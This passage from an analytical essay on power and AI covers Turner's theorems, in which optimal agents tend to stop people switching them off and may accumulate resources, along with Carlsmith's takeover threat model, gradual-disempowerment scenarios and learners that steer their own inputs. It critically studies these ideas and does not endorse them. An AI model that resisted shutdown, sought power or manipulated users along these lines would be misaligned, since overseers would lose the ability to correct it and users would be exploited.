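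The condition about control may show that the designers lack power, but not that the system has it. Nobody controls a landslide, and it can affect people. Only the ability to do otherwise could distinguish the chatbot from the landslide. If that means the chatbot would have answered a different question differently, then acid has the ability too, since it would not have corroded the zinc if someone had waxed the metal first. If it means an ability to weigh reasons or pursue aims, a system must have that ability before it can have power, and a lack of human control is no evidence that it does. Lazar also observes that chatbots refuse some requests because of their makers' terms of service. In those refusals, at least, the company governs users through the chatbot.

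A more radical proposal comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022), who held that researchers should not decide in advance that only humans act. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers down as a police officer might. Latour wrote that non-human actors can also allow, encourage and block, among other things. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, adds that they can seek power. It defines power as an ability to act, to affect others strongly or to control them. By its definition, a thing seeks power if its present way of operating tends to continue in a way that would give it more power, and no wish or plan is required.

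The article applies the idea to chatbots. Their developers say that better versions will need more data and more computing equipment, so the future of chatbots depends on people continuing to use them. Chatbots flatter users and remember earlier conversations. People may come to rely on them and type in more material that developers can use for training. The article criticises warnings about malevolent machines for ascribing human motives to statistical processes, and it doesn't infer that chatbots have secret motives.

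This definition applies to much more than machines. A river that cuts back through a ridge can capture a neighbouring stream's water, which lets it cut faster. The river seeks power by the article's definition. A follower of Latour could accept this, but "seek" would then no longer distinguish things that try another route when they meet an obstacle from things that merely grow. The description of chatbots also mixes what the chatbot does with what its makers want, since a company may make its chatbot agreeable to keep its customers. Abizadeh would say the article describes entity power, which a fire has too. Busch-Jensen would call it force, which he distinguishes from power because force only produces effects.

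### The song program

If the song program favours nothing, it fails Abizadeh's welcome test and has no power over the listeners, however much it changes their taste. The company trains the program to make accurate predictions, but this doesn't show that the program favours them, because the company chose that target and the program would adapt to a different one. Even if the program had this preference, it would favour the change in taste only if the change made listeners easier to predict. To pass the linkage test, it would also have to rank songs as it does because of that preference.

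Some people involved with the service may have power. Suppose a manager notices the change in taste, likes it and leaves the ranking alone for that reason. From then on, she exercises power over the listeners by intentionally not acting. Now suppose a record company could withdraw its songs, and the service's engineers promote them to give it no cause for complaint. The record company gets what it wants without asking, which is elicitory power. A singer whose songs rise only because they resemble popular ones has no such power, because the ranking would stay the same even if she wanted people to hear less of her.

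The listeners also have some power over the list, since someone who starts to prefer jazz and plays it will soon see more jazz. This power is limited because most people choose from the songs near the top, so the program gets little data on what they would have played if shown other songs.

Lukes would probably hold the company responsible even if no manager had noticed anything, as long as someone could reasonably have been expected to check. It is less clear whether the company meets Lazar's condition about control, because it can change the ranking whenever it likes but has no reason to while it is unaware of the change in taste. Hayward could treat the ranking, the listeners' habit of choosing from the top and the regular retraining as boundaries on what people get to hear. She could then ask whether the listeners have any say in those boundaries, without needing to find anyone at fault.

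## How influence can accumulate without an agent

A river that captures a neighbouring stream gains influence over the land around it without wanting anything. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think programs, companies and economies could gain influence over people in much the same way. Others think only something that plans could gain enough influence to be dangerous.

### Optimisers and agents

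A ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley rolls to the bottom, and if pushed partway back up, it rolls down again. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, counts the ball and the valley together as an optimising system, because the system moves from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of outcomes and recovers when disturbed. A growing tree also meets these conditions, because it continues to grow towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls in motion don't, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't either, because a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back.

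A fire under a pot of water also qualifies, though only weakly. The water reaches boiling point whatever its starting temperature, and returns to it if somebody adds cold water, until the pot boils dry.

Flint thinks that optimisation comes in degrees. A robot that makes sure the ball reaches the bottom will get it there even if somebody builds a barrier across the slope. The robot also makes the system easier to redirect. A tiny change to its code could make it carry the ball to the top instead, while no tiny change to the valley would make the ball roll uphill. Flint suggests that being easy to redirect may bring us closer to the idea of an agent. But he sees no need to find the part of a system that does the optimising, since some systems, such as trees, have no such part. According to *Defining optimization*, researchers still have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

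A ball in a valley is not an agent, so agency needs a separate test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

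They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to the left and fails if it keeps heading right.

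The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same about many AI systems, in which the training process adapts but the trained program no longer does. By this test, the song program is not an agent between retrainings. The program and its retraining together may be one, because the rankings would change if listeners began to respond to them differently.

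Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower test, which he calls agentic planning. A system passes if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill fail. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, passes because it plans its moves, although its model of the world covers only the board.

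### How a variant spreads

Evolution is a clear case of something gaining influence without a plan. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins used the word "replicator" for anything that is copied, and called a replicator "active" if its nature affects its chance of being copied. A gene is an active replicator if its effects on the body carrying it change how many offspring that body leaves. A sheet of paper is also one if what is written on it affects whether people photocopy it.

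A gene can also affect other animals' bodies. Dawkins discusses the lancet fluke, a parasitic worm that spends part of its life in ants but has to get into a grazing animal, such as a sheep, to breed. One larva lodges in the ant's nerve tissue. In the evening, the infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on it, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke doesn't know what a sheep is, but it has this effect on ants because flukes whose ants climbed left more descendants than flukes whose ants stayed on the ground. In the wide sense of the word, the fluke is an agent and the ant is the patient it acts on.

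A small advantage is enough for a variant to take over a population. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population carries a variant whose numbers grow 10 per cent faster per generation than those of the rest. At the start there is one carrier for every 99 others. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99. Carriers become the majority when 1.1ⁿ exceeds 99, which takes 49 generations. After 72 generations they make up more than 90 per cent. Even with an advantage of 1 per cent, they would become the majority in 462 generations.

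The calculation doesn't require a plan, or even that the variant grow in number. If the rest of the population shrank by 10 per cent each generation, the variant would shrink by only 1 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and it would still come to make up nearly all of the population as the whole population died out. The calculation does assume that the advantage lasts, which it often doesn't in nature, because hosts and competitors evolve too. A variant can also gain a larger share of a population without gaining influence. The fluke's genes influence ants because each copy helps to change what an ant does, but a gene could spread without changing anything outside the bodies that carry it.

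The fluke also shows that the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues can cover things that are not intentional agents. If sheep began to graze only at noon, a single fluke would still make its ant climb in the evening, so it fails the test. But over many generations, flukes whose ants climb at noon might replace the others. The lineage therefore adapts to the effects of its behaviour and passes the test if we count natural selection as part of the system, even though it has no aims and no view of its situation.

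A planner can deal with an obstacle before it arrives, but selection acts only afterwards. If a health ministry announces that hospitals will switch to a new antibiotic next year, the company that makes the old one can start preparing for the loss at once. Bacteria cannot prepare. Some may survive the new drug because of a mutation they already carry, but their descendants spread only after the drug has killed the others. An investor can also accept a loss now for a gain later. Selection cannot work this way, because variants that do badly now leave fewer descendants, even if they would have done well later. Finally, a planner can deal with an obstacle that has no precedent. Selection has produced animals that seem to look ahead, such as squirrels that bury nuts, but only because winter had come many times before.

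### Companies, economies and states

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied similar ideas to AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt officials and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. They come to dominate large systems unless something competes with or suppresses them. Developers train an AI system by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Christiano worried that a program that sought influence would also score well, since doing well in training is a good way to get people to use it. Developers then couldn't use the scores to tell it apart from a program that simply did its job. He said he didn't know how often training would produce such programs.

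Christiano's examples combine two mechanisms, selection and planning. A company that happens to be organised for growth may gain influence just because fast-growing companies come to make up more of the economy. But if a program does well in training so that people will use it, it understands its situation and has a plan. Selection explains how such a program could come to exist and survive, but most of the danger comes from its planning.

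In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that leads to much the same outcome whichever agents take part in it. In his main example, companies hand over their management to AI systems because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually use up things that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water. If one company held back, others would take its place. The companies and their AI managers may all be agents, but none of them needs to aim at the outcome.

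*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems could run without human work and thought. In the United States, payment for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. If AI systems could do nearly all of the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to supply what those people want. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were represented.

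People can gradually lose control to AI systems even if none of those systems seeks power. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less of what the economy does, and an extreme one, in which they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that no single agent causes. It concludes that much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people's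 needs are met.

The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while some essential work still needed people, those people could withhold their labour and would keep some influence. The disruption might also slow the progress that causes it, since if customers lost their incomes, the economy might not be able to keep paying for better machines.

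It is also unclear who would gain the influence that workers lost. If people own the machines, the income goes to the owners, and power passes from many people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that AI systems may work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to supervise them effectively. But even owners who could not supervise the systems effectively and never gave an instruction would have what Abizadeh calls elicitory power if the systems would do something different whenever the owners wanted something different.

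If people lost power, perhaps nobody would gain it. A landslide that closes a road leaves drivers with fewer places to go, but it does not gain the freedom they lose. When Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered, they mean that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, which describes only a loss. In some of their scenarios, AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and so gain influence. But an economy could reach a point where nobody steers it, and then people would have lost power without anything else having power over them.

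### Two measures that mention no will

Researchers have also tried to measure power in ways that would apply to a machine as easily as to a person. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment. They treat a thing's actions as signals that it sends into the world, and they ask how much information about those signals later reaches its own sensors. If *A* is the action and *S* is the later sensor reading, then

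empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

Here *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits the reading reveals about the action. It depends on how often the thing takes each action, and the maximum is its highest value over all possible frequencies. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it for the most information a telephone line can carry.

A device with four buttons that reliably produce four distinguishable results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons did the same thing, it would have none. The mouse on the ice has only about 0.19 bits per move, because the square where it ends up is weak evidence of which way it tried to go. It would have the same amount if it slid the wrong way three times out of four, since the square would be equally good evidence, and none if it slid each way half the time.

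The formula requires a thing to have alternative actions, but not to want or choose anything. A fire that can only heat the pot has one possible action, so its empowerment is zero even though it changes the water. If the stove has a knob that varies the height of the flame, we could count the different heights as the stove's actions. The stove would then have some empowerment, even though the cook turns the knob. Empowerment therefore measures how much difference a thing's possible outputs would make, but not whether the thing controls which of them occurs. Reid thought that such control was essential to power.

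The computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues proposed a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it before criticising the conclusions they drew. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It gives later rewards less weight, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the largest total of weighted rewards that the agent can get if it starts there. Since we don't know which rewards the agent has, we take the average over all those it might have:

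POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, so only its ability to shape the future counts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose the agent can move from its present state to any one of three others and must then stay there forever. The reward in each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the rewards are independent. The agent does best by moving to the state with the highest reward, where it receives a total of γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The fraction in the formula cancels this factor, so the agent's POWER is the expected value of the highest reward. The chance that all three rewards are below *x* is *x*³, so the expected highest reward is 3/4. It would be 1/2 if the agent could reach only one state, and in general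 it is *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* states.

Each further option adds less than the one before. Nine options give 0.9, and no number of options can give more than 1. An agent that already had nine would gain little by taking a thousand more from somebody else, unless it cared mostly about a few rare outcomes. Such an agent is unlikely when rewards are drawn this way.

POWER is a property of a position, regardless of what occupies it. A program that chose its chess moves at random might reach a position with many good continuations, and that position would have high POWER even though the program wanted nothing. To predict that an occupant will seek positions with more POWER, we need further assumptions about the occupant.

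### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner and his colleagues proved that a state which offers more options has at least as much POWER as one which offers fewer, for most ways of assigning rewards. By "most" they mean that, of all the ways to swap the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moves that keep more options open tend to be the best ones. Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which is one permanent outcome, or go through a door that leads to nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, and only the final outcome matters, going through the door is the better choice nine times out of ten. Turner and his colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjectured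 that they would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorems concern an agent that always acts optimally and whose total reward is the sum of separate rewards for each step. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally and assumed only that changing its settings could redirect it towards different outcomes. The original model does not include the training that gives an agent its goals.

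Thorstad thinks this omission undermines the conclusion. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two values, he would rob her. If we also add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of swapping the values favour a crime. He is still no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He argues that, similarly, a highly intelligent system with reasonable training would not need luck to prefer being switched off to harming people.

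In another objection, Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be the best choice. One could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, presumably that is because an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting sheep for ever and being switched off. But then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether an agent will want to go there.

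Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that discussions often conflate: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Having more POWER is likewise compatible with wanting to benefit humanity.

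The objection about swapped values works against anyone who treats the theorems as forecasts of what trained systems will do. Thorstad's reasons for expecting good values from training are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it doesn't show that a system working towards a goal over thousands of steps would always act on it.

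Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker claim than Turner's with fewer assumptions. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", or assignments of probabilities to final outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises its expected utility, where its utilities measure how much it values each outcome and are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose it, and almost certain to if it widens the range in every direction. Staying in existence usually gives an agent more power, because an agent that survives can either do nothing, which has much the same results as ceasing to exist, or do something else.

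However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank all positions and still predict what such an agent will tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. We cannot say which position gives more power until we know something about what the agent wants.

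The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent that maximises expected utility could do better. Tarsney infers that the theory predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have many rivals and pursuing power is risky. He adds that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

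Tarsney's and Thorstad's conclusions are compatible. Thorstad disputes that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random ones, and Tarsney does not claim that they will. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should expect it to prefer more power in certain choices, but what we know about its training may change that expectation.

### Why Carlsmith relies on planning

Carlsmith argues that people may build capable planning systems whose goals they have not managed to control, and that some of these may permanently take power from humanity. In 2021 he put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. He acknowledges that AI could do serious damage without seeking power. But a system that did not seek power would be limited to the power it already had, and would not try to keep it when people tried to stop the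 system. Carlsmith compares the damage to contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time.

Carlsmith admits that harmful self-copying things, such as pathogens and computer viruses, are a closer comparison, but says that they too lack the relevant kind of agency. The history of antibiotics suggests that this matters less than he thinks. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would produce resistant bacteria. Bacteria do not plan, and people noticed the resistance early, yet it has continued to spread, partly because each patient and farmer gains by using the drugs while everybody shares the harm. The companies in Critch's example are in a similar position, since each would lose by holding back. The history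 of antibiotics shows that people can see a harmful process coming and still fail to stop it, even when nothing in the process is trying to resist them. It does not show that such a process could cause a catastrophe on the scale Carlsmith discusses, since resistant bacteria have not come close to disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith says Critch wants researchers to concentrate on cases with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably make a single system behave as they intend. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people could still lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its designers intend, because the pressure comes from competition between the systems' users.

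A process that begins without planners may produce them. Carlsmith suggests that training a system hard enough on a task such as predicting text could lead it to make plans internally, without its designers intending or even noticing this. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that natural selection doesn't plan, but selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. This shows that selection can produce planners, but not that it usually does. Bacteria and grasses have been under selection for a very long time and have spread over most of the earth without planning.

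Carlsmith puts more weight on the usefulness of planning, which gives people a reason to build systems that plan. He says he would be considerably less worried if planning turned out not to be especially useful for the tasks people want done. He is cautious about how useful it will be, because people have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task.

He also notes that a system can plan even if none of its parts does. A company might use one program to generate business plans, a second to predict how much money each would make, a third to predict whether a panel of people would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. None of these programs would be trying to increase the company's earnings, but together they would do what a chief executive does. Someone who inspected the programs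 one at a time would find no planner, although the combined system would pass Carlsmith's test.

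## Influence from systems that only predict or advise

A program that only answers questions can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. A forecast of rain does not make it rain, but people can read a forecast of their own behaviour and change what they do. Although such a program seems to do even less than a fire, which heats water directly, one of its answers may affect how thousands of people act.

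### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Traffic forecasts also change the routes drivers take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol, which may deter the crime.

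A bank run shows how this works in numbers. Suppose a program publishes a forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw their money this week. Some depositors need cash anyway, and others withdraw because they expect many people to do so. If the published forecast is *f*, the share who withdraw is

share = 0.1 + 0.8*f*.

In this example, a forecast that a fraction *f* of depositors will withdraw leads a fraction 0.1 + 0.8*f* to do so. A forecast of zero is wrong, because a tenth of the depositors then withdraw. The only forecast that comes true is 0.5, the solution of *f* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*. A program that publishes only true forecasts therefore causes half the depositors to withdraw, five times as many as would after a forecast of zero.

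The program can reach this point without anyone aiming at it. Suppose it replaces its forecast each week with the share that withdrew the week before. Starting from zero, its next forecasts will be 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and after 18 updates it will be within one percentage point of 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" when retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle on one model. For example, if drivers avoid a bridge they expect to be busy, a forecast that 20 per cent will use it might lead 80 per cent to use it. The retrained forecast of 80 per cent would then lead only 20 per cent to use it, and the forecasts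 would alternate for ever.

A stable model can have larger errors than other models. Suppose the bank program's score is the average squared difference between its forecast and what each depositor does, counting a withdrawal as 1 and staying as 0. If a share *p* withdraws after a forecast *f*, the score is *p* − 2*pf* + *f*², which in this example equals 0.1 + 0.6*f* − 0.6*f*². This is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 but only 0.1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The forecast of 0.5 is the only one that comes true, but it has the worst score because it leaves the depositors evenly divided, which makes each one hardest to predict. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are slightly wrong, but they make the depositors behave more alike. These two forecasts score equally well, even though a tenth of the depositors withdraw after the first and nine tenths after the second. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar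 mathematical case, in which methods that search for a stable model end up at the one with the largest error.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias increases with the forecast. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points, then a forecast of 75 per cent comes true. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a smaller average error, although heads then comes up only 77 per cent of the time, because the exaggeration adds less error than the coin's greater predictability removes.

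We also can't tell from a program's accuracy whether it only predicted an outcome or also helped to cause it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a program can shape the data and still make predictions that no practical computation could distinguish from the true outcomes. The company retrains the song program on plays that the program's rankings have influenced. If the program stabilises under retraining, it will accurately predict what people play, but the company won't learn what they would have played after a different ranking. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, some methods of reaching stability may favour models whose data vary less.

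### Whose power the measurements show

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this kind of influence into a measure. They consider a firm, the people who use its service, and the changes the firm could make to its predictions. For each possible change *f*, they ask how far each person's behaviour would move from what it is now, and they average the answers. Performative power is the largest average the firm could produce:

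performative power = max over *f* of the average of dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*)).

Here *z*(*u*) describes what person *u* does now, *z*_f(*u*) describes what that person would do after the change, and "dist" is the investigator's chosen measure of difference. In the bank example, suppose the current forecast is zero and everyone who would withdraw after a low forecast would also withdraw after a high one. By forecasting that everyone will withdraw, the forecaster could raise the share from 0.1 to 0.9, so its performative power is 0.8. If the current forecast were 0.5, its performative power would be 0.4.

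A firm can make its predictions more accurate by learning what people already do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video service might reward creators for making similar videos each week to make their audiences more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering. In their model, a monopoly can have a great deal of performative power, especially if it can treat each customer differently, while two competing firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none.

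Performative power is a measure of the power of the firm that chooses the predictions, not of the program that makes them. But an investigator can apply the measure without knowing what the firm wants or whether the firm achieves it, so it includes changes the firm could cause only by accident. A music service that could greatly change its listeners' taste, but didn't know in which direction, would have high performative power. It would have little of what Abizadeh calls agent power, because it couldn't use the effect to get what it wanted.

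In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in online search. More than 80 people used a browser extension that rearranged search results before they appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, the researchers collected about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where these naturally occur, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but the participants used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

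The extension chose the arrangements at random, so the difference can't be due to top results being better. Clicks therefore depended partly on the order of the results, not only on what people already wanted. The researchers tried only a few cautious rearrangements, which makes the figures a lower bound on the search engines' power. However, the figures come from a small group of people and cover only clicks.

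Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a legal case in mind. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The researchers rearranged search results themselves to measure how much Google could affect web traffic, whereas the Commission's case was about how Google had used that ability when it changed its algorithm. In both the experiment and the case, the power belongs to the company, which exercises it through the algorithm.

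### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

A program might learn to steer a company's customers even if nobody at the company decided that it should. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this happens. They call an incentive "hidden" if a program learns as though the incentive were absent, and "revealed" if the program would learn to respond to it.

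In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict, so a bad prediction now reduced the error later. The program consisted only of its two current predictions, which it adjusted after each round, so it could not form a plan.

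In the other test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round but raised it by a whole point in the next. A program that always cooperated would score zero in each round, while one that always defected would lose half a point each time. Krueger and colleagues trained the program to maximise only its current reward, so they intended it to defect.

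With ordinary training, the programs almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests. Programs that had made their own later rounds easier scored better when the best were chosen for copying, so selection spread their behaviour, as it spreads a fluke's effect on ants.

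Some programs even failed when copying took place after every round, before an act of cooperation could be rewarded. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the reward for that. Copying then favours cooperators even though their latest act of cooperation has only lowered their scores. A similar correlation seems to have led a standard learning method, which involved no copying, to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

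The researchers also simulated a news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built the effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are in real services, but it does show that a different training method can increase them while the program's stated goal remains the same.

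The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited another. This largely worked in the two small tests but not in the simulated news service.

Later researchers have studied the problem in language models. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) groups Krueger's experiments with work by Pan and colleagues (2024) on feedback loops in these models and by Williams and colleagues (2025) on manipulation by models optimised for user feedback.

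The song program could develop the same problem through an ordinary business practice. Suppose the company gives several versions of the program to different groups of listeners for a year and keeps the version that predicts best at the end. It may select a version that has made its listeners easier to predict, though the managers might think they were only choosing the most accurate one. Retraining the program on last month's plays, by contrast, does not reward a ranking for its later effects on taste.

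### The proposal for a "Scientist AI"

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-agentic system, which they call a Scientist AI, as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading AI companies are trying to build. They intend it to explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and a second component that answers questions by drawing inferences. They hope it could help with scientific research, including research on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build.

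The proposal thus removes the system's own actions and the aim of pleasing its users, which is an obvious reason to flatter them. However, people may still act on its answers. In the bank example, if depositors will read the machine's forecast, the only true forecast it can give is 0.5. One remedy is to ask a conditional question, such as what share of depositors would withdraw if the published forecast were zero. The true answer is a tenth, whatever anyone then publishes. A person still has to decide what to publish and can consider the effect on depositors.

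Conditional questions are especially useful when more than one forecast would come true. Suppose a tenth of the depositors withdraw if the published forecast is below one half, and nine tenths withdraw otherwise. A forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would then come true if published, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. If the machine has to publish one of them, some detail of its design will determine which, perhaps the order in which it tries possible answers. The machine would then determine whether the bank has a run, although it has no preference about the outcome. Reid would deny that this is power, because nothing in the machine controls which answer it gives. By the measure of influence, though, the effect is very large, since eight tenths of the depositors would have acted differently under the other forecast.

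Oberman objects to relying on passive systems because "anything optimized for approval" has a goal, even if it only talks. This doesn't apply directly to a Scientist AI, which isn't designed to please anyone. But if a company built several versions and kept the one its customers rated highest, it would be selecting for approval, and might end up with the version that told customers what they wanted to hear.

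Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail raises a separate difficulty, because removing agency from one part of a system does not remove it from the whole. If an AI agent may act only when the Scientist AI judges the action safe, the combined system still acts, and the Scientist AI's judgements help determine what it does. As in Carlsmith's example of a company run by several programs, a system may pursue a goal even if one of its parts has none. This need not defeat the purpose of a guardrail, since a part without goals may still be easier to trust.

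In 2026, Oberman still cites the proposal as a model for safe design, part of a longer tradition of making AI safe by only letting it answer questions. He challenges an assumption of that tradition: that people keep control of what they do if they are free to ignore advice.

### An adviser whose influence grows with use

Oberman grants that people can ignore any single piece of advice, but points out that the share they follow may grow over time. For example, a driver who asks an assistant for directions finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, she follows every turn and could not work out the route herself. She still goes to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

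In his model, a person follows the advice with probability *ε* in each round and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. This share, *ε*, is the adviser's influence, and it changes from one round to the next:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

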